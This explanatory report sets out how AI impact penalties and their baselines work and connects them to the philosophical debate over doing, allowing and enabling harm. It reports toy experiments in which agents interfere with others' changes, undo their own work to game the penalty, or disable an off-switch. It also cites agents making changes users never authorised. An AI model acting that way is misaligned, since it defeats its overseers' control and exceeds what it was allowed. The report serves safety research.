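# Enabling harm and withdrawing aid: how AI impact baselines classify them

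## What is an impact baseline, and what are doing, allowing and enabling harm?

An impact baseline is the state of the world against which designers measure the changes an AI agent has made. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly gets no extra reward for avoiding a vase in its way, and its designers could never list every object it should leave alone. They can instead subtract an amount from the reward, called an impact penalty, whenever the world departs from the baseline. Researchers usually take the baseline to be what would have happened had the agent done nothing.

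Measuring an agent against its own inaction is related to the old question in moral philosophy of whether it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen. Philosophers have argued for decades about cases that don't fit neatly into either category, such as switching off a safeguard, ending a protective service or taking away the thing that kept someone safe. Each leaves a person exposed to a danger that somebody or something else created. Engineers designed impact baselines for a different problem, but their formulas still assign a number to these cases.

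### Doing, allowing and the cases in between

A man pushes a boulder down a hill and it crushes someone below. Another man stands on a pier holding a life preserver and lets a swimmer drown. Either man could have kept the person who died alive, but most people would say that the first killed someone and the second let someone die. Philosophers call the first case doing harm and the second allowing harm.

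Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* show that the distinction does not depend on intention. A driver who runs over a pedestrian without noticing has killed without intending to, while a man who leaves a child to drown to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. The distinction also does not clearly depend on movement. The philosopher Philippa Foot observed that an actor who stays at home on the night generally spoils the performance by doing nothing. Jonathan Bennett described a benefactor who lets a starving child die by picking up the telephone and cancelling a payment. Not everyone accepts these examples. They matter for impact penalties because an inaction baseline compares acting with not acting, which may not match the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

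The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. In an example from Frances Kamm, a driver is taking five people to hospital for anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches the town, and one person is blocking the road. It seems wrong to drive over the one to save the five. Yet a rescuer who can reach either one drowning swimmer or five others should normally save the five, even though this allows the one to drown.

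The doctrine is about justification more than blame. James Rachels tried to refute it in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have taken far more to justify. He noted that the police can override a householder's right to privacy more easily than an ordinary citizen can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen.

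Quinn's positive argument rests on the idea that a person's body is his own. If others might injure or kill him whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that one could divide rights into groups in other ways and give any of those groups precedence, with a rationale no worse than Quinn's. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its outcomes, reject the doctrine altogether.

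Doing harm is harder to tell apart from allowing it when someone removes a thing that stood between a threat and its victim. In a case by Jeff McMahan, a firefighter puts a self-standing net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, then leaves to do other work. The man's enemy takes the net away, and the man dies. The enemy seems to have killed him. In another case, a doctor takes one patient off a respirator to save five who have just arrived. In a third, also from McMahan, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save people in a remote village, and he phones to stop it. The doctor and the man who phones seem only to let people die. But they both act, as the enemy does, and in all three cases the threat already existed.

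To enable harm is to remove an obstacle that would have stopped an existing threat from reaching its victim. Foot, who established the term in the debate, counted enabling as a form of allowing, but many philosophers disagree. To withdraw aid is to end help or protection that one has been providing, either by acting or by ceasing to act. The same conduct can be both, as when a doctor disconnects a respirator he connected himself. It also matters a great deal whether a protection is self-sustaining, meaning that it stays in place without further effort or resources from the provider. The firefighter's net is self-sustaining once it is in place, unlike a respirator that the hospital has to keep running.

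A town below a rising river illustrates these differences. In each version of the example, only a gate, a pump or a movable wall protects the town. Engineers have closed the gate upstream, and it stays shut on its own. The pump carries water away only while an AI agent keeps it running. The wall holds the river back without help once someone has set it up, but the agent can take it and use it elsewhere. Who set up the wall and who owns it can vary. Opening the gate, leaving the pump or taking the wall floods the town, which then stays flooded. The town's value is 0 in each time step when it is dry and −10 in each step when it is flooded, so flooding is a loss of 10.

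### The penalised reward

Impact penalties belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Time runs in steps. At step t the world is in a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the world moves on to the state sₜ₊₁. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the following reward in place of the plain one:

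r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The baseline state is s′. The deviation measure d turns the gap between the actual state and s′ into a number, and β sets how heavily that number counts against the task.

Suppose a robot can save a second or two by walking through a vase, and has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the short cut but not the large reward for the omelette, so the robot goes round the vase and still cooks. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette no matter how much someone wanted it.

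The inaction baselines depend on a special action called the no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that time step. For an agent at a pump, a no-op is a step without pumping.

### Three baselines, and why designers moved from one to the next

The obvious baseline is the starting state, s′ₜ = s₀, which is the world as it was when the agent began acting. It works well where the agent is the only source of change. In other environments, using it attributes every change to the agent, even the movement of a clock's hands.

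Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world called Sushi to show the result. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square along after each of the agent's actions, towards a hungry diner who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty measured from the starting state counts it as damage. With either of the two main deviation measures, explained in the next part, the agent took the sushi off the belt. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues had tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the failure. They call the behaviour interference. By the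 same reasoning, a starting-state penalty in the river town would give the agent a reason to hold the gate shut against engineers who had decided to open it.

The initial inaction baseline removes this fault. It sets s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start. The diner eats in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. In Sushi, penalties with this baseline came close to the best possible score.

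In an older version of the inaction baseline, proposed in 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein defined inaction as the agent never having been switched on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that this is not quite the same as the agent being present but idle, since its mere presence can influence its surroundings. In the river example, if the town had never acquired the agent, it might have hired someone else to work the pump. With the agent installed and idle, perhaps nobody would have thought to do so. This report calls Armstrong and Levinstein's version the never-deployed baseline.

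The weakness of the initial inaction baseline is that the actual world differs from it as soon as the agent achieves anything. If the task was to save something that would otherwise have been destroyed, the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the thing survives, so it can gain by undoing its work after collecting the reward. Researchers call this offsetting. In one experiment, agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be smashed.

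*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop it. Here s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the state the world would be in if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its last action. Both branches share everything before that action, so the agent is penalised for a given change only once, at the step in which it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. A no-op incurs no penalty because it matches the baseline exactly. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the idea in a revised version of their paper.

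As a side effect of this design, each new comparison starts from a world that already includes the agent's past actions. Suppose the river is low and nothing threatens the town, and the agent pumps a reservoir's water towards the town. The water arrives two steps later. Right after the action, the town is dry both in the actual world and in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. By the time the streets flood, the baseline contains the water too, so the penalty is zero again, even though the agent has plainly done harm.

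The remedy is the inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designers run one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state and compare the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues average the value V along each rollout, giving less weight to later steps:

RV(sₜ) = (1 − γ) · [V(sₜ) + γ · V(one no-op later) + γ² · V(two no-ops later) + …]

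The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and in the river example it is 0.9. In the rollout from the actual state, the town is dry for two steps and flooded ever after, while in the rollout from the baseline it stays dry throughout. The difference is 0.1 × 10 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + …), or 8.1. It would have been 10 if the water had arrived at once and 9 if it had taken one step. In general, a lasting flood that begins k steps into the rollout makes a difference of 10 × 0.9ᵏ.

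### Measuring the gap

A deviation measure quantifies how different two states are, and an early one was based on how hard it is to get from one state back to the other. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γᵣᴺ under the policy that gets from x to y best, where N is the number of steps taken and γᵣ is a separate discount factor. If y is three steps away and γᵣ is 0.99, R is about 0.97; if y can't be reached, R is 0. Unreachability is then 1 − R(s; s′). With γᵣ set to 1, it measures only whether s′ can be reached from s. Its flaw is that every irreversible change gets the same maximum value, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

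Relative reachability mends this by looking at all states and not just the baseline:

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The formula averages, over all |S| states x, how much harder x has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner puts more states out of reach than pushing it along a wall, so it gets a larger penalty. In a test of that choice, agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer, safer path under all three baselines, and agents with the unreachability penalty never did.

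Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their attainable utility measure starts from a set of N auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Vᵣ(s) is the most reward that the agent could still collect from state s if it pursued that function alone. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation the measure is

AU(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

Turner and colleagues define the penalty in terms of actions, summing |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| over the auxiliary functions, where ∅ is the no-op and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect under function i after taking the given action. They hypothesize that an agent which keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also keep its ability to pursue the right one if the designers later correct its instructions. They used thirty randomly generated functions by default, and in one test as few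 as five were enough.

Both measures have the general form Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)), where x ranges over some sources of value, wₓ is a weight and f determines how the difference is counted. They are proxies, because they measure what the agent could still reach or achieve from a state rather than how the people in it fare. The river example instead uses the town itself as the only source of value, with a weight of 1.

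The rule f can be either the truncated difference or the absolute difference. The usual form of relative reachability uses the truncated difference, f(d) = max(d, 0), which counts only losses. Attainable utility uses the absolute difference, f(d) = |d|, which counts both gains and losses. If the town is flooded but dry in the baseline, both rules give 10. If the town is dry but flooded in the baseline, the truncated rule gives 0 and the absolute rule gives 10, so the absolute rule penalizes an agent as much for saving the town as for drowning it.

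Turner and colleagues had a reason for accepting this. Suppose the designers would shut the agent down if it did nothing. An agent that avoids shutdown can then do more than it could in the baseline. The absolute difference penalises this gain, whereas a rule that counts only losses would not. Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making changes that people want.

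In the results of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), each choice fails where the reasoning predicts. All four agents in the table use an attainable utility penalty with rollouts.

| Baseline and difference rule | Leaves other people's changes alone | Does not undo its own work | Leaves the off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, absolute | yes | yes | yes |
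| Starting state, absolute | no | yes | no |
| Initial inaction, absolute | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise, truncated | yes | yes | no |

One entry is open to dispute, because penalties with the starting-state baseline did leave the off-switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' runs. The two groups' results agree on the effect of the difference rule. With the initial inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents disabled the switch under the truncated rule and left it alone under the absolute one. All of these are toy worlds, and both groups gave the agents in these comparisons a perfect model of what a no-op would lead to, which nobody has for a real river.

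### Whether anything has replaced these baselines

The definitions come from papers published between 2017 and 2020. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues called for a new baseline, arguing that designers sometimes want an agent to undo what it has done. No clear successor has turned up. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, and pairs it with a penalty that counts only losses.

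Their experiment also shows that such a penalty gives an agent no reason to rescue someone already in danger. It re-creates the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. At first, the agent earns reward only for reaching a goal square quickly. In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the shortest path. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat and accidentally freed the person 98.7% of the time. Adding the impact penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3%. The rate rose to 99.8% only when Tong and colleagues added a separate term that rewards the agent for improving the other person's prospects. The impact penalty discouraged smashing vats, but the person's predicament was already part of the baseline, so leaving them there incurred no penalty.

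The utility function in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also includes the attainable utility penalty, as one term among several, to steer the agent away from irreversible actions that its human overseer has not approved. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use something close to the never-deployed baseline. They define baseline value as the value attained if no agent is deployed, and they treat any performance below it as detrimental. They use this standard to judge an agent's whole career, not to penalize each step, so it is only a partial alternative to the stepwise baseline.

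*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the side effects of language-model agents by counting the changes they make beyond what the user authorised. In its benchmark of 201 office tasks, agents built on 11 frontier models made such changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. This measure can give a different result from any inaction baseline, because an agent authorised to open the gate could flood the town without making an unauthorised change.

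## Is removing a barrier doing harm, allowing it, or neither?

Philosophers who ask whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm tend to argue from the same few cases. Four come up repeatedly, including the ones about the net, the respirator and the phone call:

- Burning Building: An enemy of a man who has jumped from a burning building pulls away the self-standing net that a firefighter has put below him, and the man dies.
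- Hospital: A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator, and the patient will die if anyone moves or disconnects him. The doctor disconnects him to save five new arrivals who will die without it.
- Impoverished Village: A man phones his accountant, who has full power of attorney, to stop him signing away 10% of the man's income through a misunderstanding. The money would have saved lives in a remote village.
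- Gallows: An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck. Someone pulls the lever that opens the trap door. The man falls, the noose tightens and he dies.

McMahan published the Burning Building case in 1993. He adapted Impoverished Village from an example of Bennett's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Samuel Rickless uses the Hospital case in a 2011 paper, and Vihvelin and Tomkow's Gallows case dates from 2005.

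The person at the lever seems to do harm, like the enemy and unlike the doctor and the man who phones. A single answer for all barrier removals therefore conflicts with the common reaction to at least two of the four cases. Someone defending such an answer can argue that the reaction is mistaken or that the case has a feature ordinary barrier removals lack.

### Removing a barrier as allowing harm

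Foot observed that people think of an event as the result of a particular sequence of earlier events. On her account, an agent can relate to a sequence that leads to harm in four ways. He can initiate it, as when he pushes a boulder down a hill, sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped, enable it by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, or forbear to prevent it when he could intervene. Initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it.

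Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, explains that Foot at first seemed to count only initiating a harmful sequence as doing harm. Foot later added sustaining one, in a footnote, reasoning that someone who keeps a sequence going starts a new stage of it.

On Foot's account, whether someone does harm doesn't depend on whether they move their body. In *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), Woollard suggests that the actor who stays at home starts, by his omission, a very short sequence that ends in a spoiled performance. In Burning Building, the enemy moves, but the man is already falling, and the enemy only removes an obstacle that was, in Foot's phrase, "holding back a train of events".

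Foot's four relations apply easily to the river town, though it is not one of her cases. On the usual reading of Foot, an agent that opens the gate or takes the wall enables the flood, an agent that leaves the pump forbears to prevent it, and in all three versions the agent merely allows the harm. Woollard, however, denies that Foot meant to class every removal of a safety net as enabling.

Quinn raised a difficulty about people who are harmed only because help has stopped. A man usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, has no time to tend the furnace, and the neighbour dies. He seems to have let the neighbour die. But it is odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left, so it is unclear which existing sequence of events he allowed to continue.

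Rickless answers that there was a threat all along, made up of the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold. Woollard thinks the timing doesn't matter. Suppose a driver knows that a boulder will crush a trapped man unless someone frees him, and drives past without helping. He allows the death whether he passes while the boulder is rolling or several hours earlier. Woollard argues that what matters is whether the harmful sequence is "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour. She concedes that this phrase still needs an explanation. It cannot mean causal independence, because a harm that someone allows would usually not have happened if he had behaved differently.

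Foot once argued that abortion must start a fatal sequence because the fetus faces no existing danger. In her view, a fetus in the womb is not in jeopardy but only dependent on its mother, as children depend on their parents for food. Woollard replies that if an abortion involved nothing more than withdrawing life support, it would be like a parent's failure to feed a child, and it would not matter that the fetus was not "in jeopardy". If Woollard is right, ending the pumping does not count as doing harm merely because a town has depended safely on a pump for years.

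Rickless defends the view that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm. The awkward cases for him are Burning Building and Gallows, which he handles differently.

Rickless argues that the enemy's malice distorts people's reaction to Burning Building. McMahan agrees that if the firefighter moves the net from under one falling person to catch five others, he merely allows the one to die. Rickless thinks the same is true of a passer-by who moves the net to save the five, even though the passer-by did not put it there. If Rickless is right, the enemy looks like a killer only because of his motive, and motive does not separate doing harm from allowing it.

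The comparison is imperfect because the passer-by, unlike the enemy, means no harm and saves five lives. A closer comparison would be a passer-by who sees the man falling but takes the net because he wants it for his garden. This passer-by bears the man no malice, yet it is far from obvious that he merely lets the man die.

Rickless does not dispute the common reaction to Gallows. He argues that no threatening sequence existed before the lever moved, so whoever pulled it initiated one. This seems to conflict with his answer about the furnace. If an old man's vulnerability to cold counts as part of an existing threat, it is hard to see why a man's vulnerability to gravity when he has a noose round his neck does not. Rickless could reply that the weather was getting worse, whereas nothing on the gallows was changing. But then whether opening a flood gate does harm or enables it would depend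 on the river. If the water is rising, the agent enables a flood, but if it has stood at the same level behind the gate for fifty years, opening the gate looks more like pulling the lever, and the agent does harm.

Defenders of this view usually also claim that enabling harm is morally equivalent to other ways of allowing it. However, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, uses two kinds of case to argue that enabling is harder to justify.

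Barry and Øverland describe a self-defence case in which a person can protect his own limb from a runaway cart only by removing a rock, which clears the way for another cart to kill someone else. They think he plainly may not remove it. By contrast, few people would insist that he must sacrifice a limb to rescue a stranger. If both judgements are right, enabling a death is harder to justify than failing to prevent one. But Woollard does not find it plain that removing the rock is wrong, so this example won't persuade everyone.

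The other kind involves people who act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place, or that somebody will put it in place. In the river town, families may have built houses on low ground because they reasonably expected the gate to stay shut. An agent that opens it upsets their plans, unlike a stranger who never offered protection. This argument seems stronger than the one from self-defence, since it depends less on a contested reaction to a single example. It also applies to services, because people who have good reason to expect a pump to keep running can rely on it as much as on a gate.

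Lippert-Rasmussen also objects to the cases that others use to support equivalence. Some resemble the trolley problem, in which a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, even though he then kills the one. If it is acceptable to move a net from one person to five, the reason may be the same one that makes it acceptable to turn the trolley, so it would not follow that moving the net merely allows harm. Other cases rely on the idea of a completely stable situation, which he calls elusive. It is hard to say, for example, whether anything was threatening the man on the gallows.

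### Removing a barrier as doing harm

According to Quinn, an agent does harm when his most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and allows it when that contribution is an inaction. A contribution is less direct than another if it helps explain the harm only by explaining the other contribution. Woollard illustrates this with a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. Driving on is an action, but it explains the third man's death only by explaining why she did not free him. Her most direct contribution is the failure to free him, so she allows him to die. If she instead pushed the boulder towards him to clear the road, the push would be her most direct contribution, and she would be doing harm.

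In Burning Building, no inaction comes between the enemy's taking the net and the man's death, so the enemy does harm. By the same reasoning, the doctor who disconnects the respirator and the man who phones his accountant also do harm.

On Quinn's account, whether stopping the pump does harm or allows it seems to depend on whether the pump runs on its own. An agent that switches off a pump that would have kept running does harm, while an agent that stops working a hand pump merely allows it. The town floods either way, and the agent's reasons could be the same.

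Quinn recognised that an agent can sometimes do harm without acting. Suppose a man is on a train to rescue some drowning people, and he sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train, but he lets it run on because he wants to reach the people who are drowning. Quinn thinks he kills the person on the track, because the train's movement serves his purpose. If he had failed to stop it for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have let the person die. Someone who leaves a machine running because its progress suits him may therefore be doing harm.

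Bennett objects that Quinn's account takes for granted which ways of behaving count as actions. Quinn says harm comes from an inaction when some kind of action the agent might have performed is missing. But one could also describe pushing the boulder as the absence of an action, namely leaving the boulder where it is. Quinn thought the difference between action and inaction needed no further analysis.

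Bennett's own account does not use the word "action". An agent does harm if most of the things she could have done at that moment would have avoided it, and otherwise she allows it. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm, because almost anything else she might have done would have left the slug alive. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car merely allows its death, because it would have died under most of her other options. On this account, the enemy in Burning Building does harm, because the net would have stayed where it was if he had stood still, walked away or shouted for help. The doctor and the man on the phone also do harm.

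Quinn gives two counterexamples to Bennett's account. In the first, dust will settle and close an electric circuit if Henry stays completely still, and the resulting explosion will kill Bill. Any movement by Henry would prevent it. Since most of Henry's options would save Bill, Bennett's account implies that Henry does harm by keeping still. In the second, any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and set off the explosion. Since most of his options would now kill Bill, the account implies that Henry merely allows the death if he waves an arm. Most people would say that Henry allows the death in the first case and does harm in the second.

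Bennett answered with a case in which keeping still does seem to be a way of killing. Someone finds himself sitting on a patient's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. Bennett also suggested that people are responding to a second distinction, based on whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had temporarily lost the power to act. He thinks people would be more willing to say that Henry killed Bill if Henry had to strain against muscle spasms to stay still.

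Frances Howard-Snyder's objection is harder to answer. In her example, an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor dead. A second assassin, Baxter, was watching and would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Most of the ways Sassan could have behaved would still have led to Victor's death, so on Bennett's account Sassan merely let Victor die. Bennett replied that the outcome to consider is Victor's death at that moment, which most of Sassan's other options would have delayed. Howard-Snyder showed that one can adjust the story so that Baxter's shot would have killed Victor at exactly the same time. Likewise, if a second enemy stood ready to pull the safety net away at the same instant, the first would no longer count as doing harm, although he did exactly what the original enemy did.

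The two accounts have very different moral consequences. Most philosophers conclude that if Bennett has drawn the distinction correctly, doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it, because the number of other options that would have led to the same result seems morally unimportant. Bennett explained the common preference for allowing harm by noting that it is usually easier to avoid doing harm than to prevent it. So he can say that the doctor does harm without implying that she therefore needs a stronger justification. Quinn accepts the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, so for him the classification matters a great deal. The doctor would need the kind of justification that a killing needs, and saving five lives is not normally enough. The man who phones would need one too, merely for keeping his own money. Both results are hard to accept. The village case is particularly awkward for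 Bennett, because it adapts his own story of a benefactor who lets a child die by making a phone call.

Jonathan Schaffer's 2000 observation about guns counts against treating every barrier removal as allowing harm. In many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, such as a catch that holds back a spring. If all barrier removals merely allowed harm, shooting someone with such a gun would merely allow him to die. Rickless could reply, as he does about Gallows, that nothing was threatening the victim until the trigger moved. That reply may succeed, but then the classification depends almost entirely on whether a threat already existed, rather than on whether the agent removed a barrier.

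### A third category

Several philosophers have concluded that removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He regards this as a different kind of conduct from allowing harm, but morally equivalent if other things are equal. He thinks it is worse than allowing harm when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent.

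Timothy Hall classes barrier removals as denials of resources, a separate category that he thinks also differs morally from doing and allowing harm. He argues that earlier accounts have not shown that denying someone a resource has anything significant in common with failing to act. On his view, the moral status of a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of pushing someone under water or leaving him to drown. He also thinks that rules against ordinary harming come from personal rights that exist before any political arrangement, whereas rules about denying resources do not. If Hall is right, we cannot judge whether taking the movable wall from the river town is wrong without knowing something about the property rules there.

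Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a third category, distinct from doing and allowing harm. Woollard (2019) sets out and criticises their account in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. The account uses two conditions. There is a "relevant action" if the answer to "How was the agent relevant to the harm?" refers to something she did. There is a "complete causal process" if an intact sequence links that action to the harm. Someone who does harm meets both conditions, someone who merely allows harm meets neither, and someone who enables harm meets only the first.

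In one of their examples, Sue pushes a cart, which rolls down a hill and injures Bill. Her push is a relevant action, and energy passes from her to the cart and on to Bill, so she does harm. In another version, the cart is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and Sue removes the rock. She has acted, but no causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill, so she enables harm.

Barry and Øverland also argue that doing, enabling and allowing harm differ morally. They say a person "gives rise to cost" when his location, movements or agency result in harm to someone. People who do harm or enable it give rise to cost, unless something else would have caused the harm anyway, while people who merely allow it do not. But they think someone who does harm has more control over whether he gives rise to cost than someone who enables it. They conclude that a person must sacrifice more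 to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it.

Woollard's main criticism is that neither condition is clear enough. Barry and Øverland took the idea of a relevant action from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that one can ask how a person did a harm but not how she allowed it. Woollard finds this plainly false. When she is late to collect her children, her husband asks how it happened, and she might answer that she was trying to start a broken-down car or playing with a puppy. Barry and Øverland avoid this mistake by asking how the agent was relevant to the harm, but they do not explain how to pick out the relevant fact about an agent's behaviour, or what makes it a fact about something the agent did.

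The idea of a complete causal process has a similar gap. In another example, a rock against its wheel holds a cart still at the top of the hill. Sue removes the rock, and the cart rolls down and injures Bill. Barry and Øverland say she does harm, because she releases energy stored in the cart. Woollard asks what passing on energy and releasing it have in common, and whether anything else can form part of a causal process. A bank transfer or a new law can be part of an intact sequence, although energy has little to do with how either takes effect. Barry and Øverland did not try to cover such cases, but an agent that disables a software safeguard would raise the same question.

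The example of the stationary cart also makes the river town harder to classify. If floodwater is on its way and the gate would have stopped it, opening the gate is like removing a rock from the path of a rolling cart, and the agent enables harm. If the water is already pressing against the closed gate, opening it releases stored energy, as removing the rock from the cart's wheel does, and the agent does harm. This difference would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to open the gate. Barry and Øverland meant to avoid the choice between doing and allowing, but their account faces a difficulty like the one Rickless has with threats that already exist.

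Woollard's last objection is that Barry and Øverland conflate removing a barrier with enabling harm. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. If the car is Bob's own, Woollard agrees that he enables the death. If it is Victor's, she thinks that he does harm. She would let Bob take his own car to reach a hospital after a snake bite, but not Victor's. Unusually, she treats enabling as a form of allowing but holds that it is harder to justify than allowing harm through inaction. Someone can therefore accept that enabling differs morally from other ways of allowing harm without adding a third category alongside doing and allowing.

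### How people classify removing a barrier

Psychologists distinguished causing from enabling before this debate did. In Phillip Wolff's model, people say that one thing "causes" another to reach an end state if the second had no tendency to go there and the first forces it there. They say "enables" if the second was already heading there and the first pushes it the same way. Wolff tested this with animations, such as one of fans blowing on a boat in a shallow pool, and the words people chose fitted the model. However, he was not studying harm by human agents.

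Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested how people classify such harm. They ran three experiments, each with a different 240 people recruited in the United States through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each person read one of eight short cases, so 30 people judged each case. In every case, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. In Push, John pushes the cart. In Stayback, he could put a rock in its way but does not. In Remove, he takes away a rock that would have stopped it. In Interpose, he puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way.

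Each case had two versions. In one, John knew that Tom would be hurt and could have avoided it without great sacrifice. In the other, he did not know and nobody could have expected him to. In the first experiment, people chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

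| Case | "Doing", from two options | Doing / allowing / enabling, from three options | Agreement that John should compensate Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, John knows | 83% | 80% / 7% / 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, John doesn't know | 57% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 4.87 |
| Remove, John knows | 63% | 33% / 30% / 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, John doesn't know | 20% | 13% / 23% / 63% | 2.50 |
| Interpose, John knows | 60% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 6.00 |
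| Interpose, John doesn't know | 40% | 7% / 17% / 77% | 2.60 |
| Stayback, John knows | 10% | 3% / 77% / 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, John doesn't know | 7% | 3% / 80% / 17% | 2.63 |

When people could choose only "doing harm" or "allowing harm", their answers for Remove and Interpose fell between those for Push and Stayback. Controlling for whether John knew, the odds of answering "allowing harm" were 3.7 times as high for Remove as for Push, and about nine times as high for Stayback as for Remove. When people could also choose "enabling harm", it became the most common answer for both Remove and Interpose. Barry and colleagues conclude that people recognise a third category.

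The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for removing a barrier than for putting an obstacle in the victim's way. When John knew what would happen in Remove, 11 people chose enabling, 10 chose doing and 9 chose allowing, which is about what random guessing would produce. Overall, people were more likely to answer "enabling" for Remove than for Push, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

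The results for Push are a bigger problem. When John did not know that Tom was there, 53% of people said that pushing a cart into Tom was enabling harm. No philosopher in this debate would agree, and the result suggests that some participants used "enabling" for harm that was not John's fault. Barry and Øverland claim that judgements about clear cases such as Push do not depend on what the agent knew. In these experiments, John's knowledge barely affected judgements about Stayback but greatly affected judgements about Push.

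The ratings for compensation are clearer. When John knew that Tom would be hurt, people thought he owed about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and less for merely failing to stop it. When he did not know, they thought he owed no more for removing the rock than for failing to stop the cart, and considerably more for pushing it. So people treated removing a barrier like doing harm if the agent knew what he was doing and like allowing harm if he did not, which supports the claim that it has a moral status of its own, at least for compensation. The experiment did not test how hard people think it is to justify removing a barrier beforehand, which is what the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing addresses.

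Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had already reported in 2008 that people are more likely to describe behaviour as doing harm, rather than allowing it, if they think it morally bad. They did not take this as a special problem for the distinction, since moral opinions also affect whether people call something a cause or say that somebody acted intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2020 about end-of-life decisions, that normative features determine whether people see behaviour as doing or allowing. Barry and colleagues accept that their own results may have a different explanation, because people may have responded only to whether John could foresee the harm, which differed between the two versions of each case.

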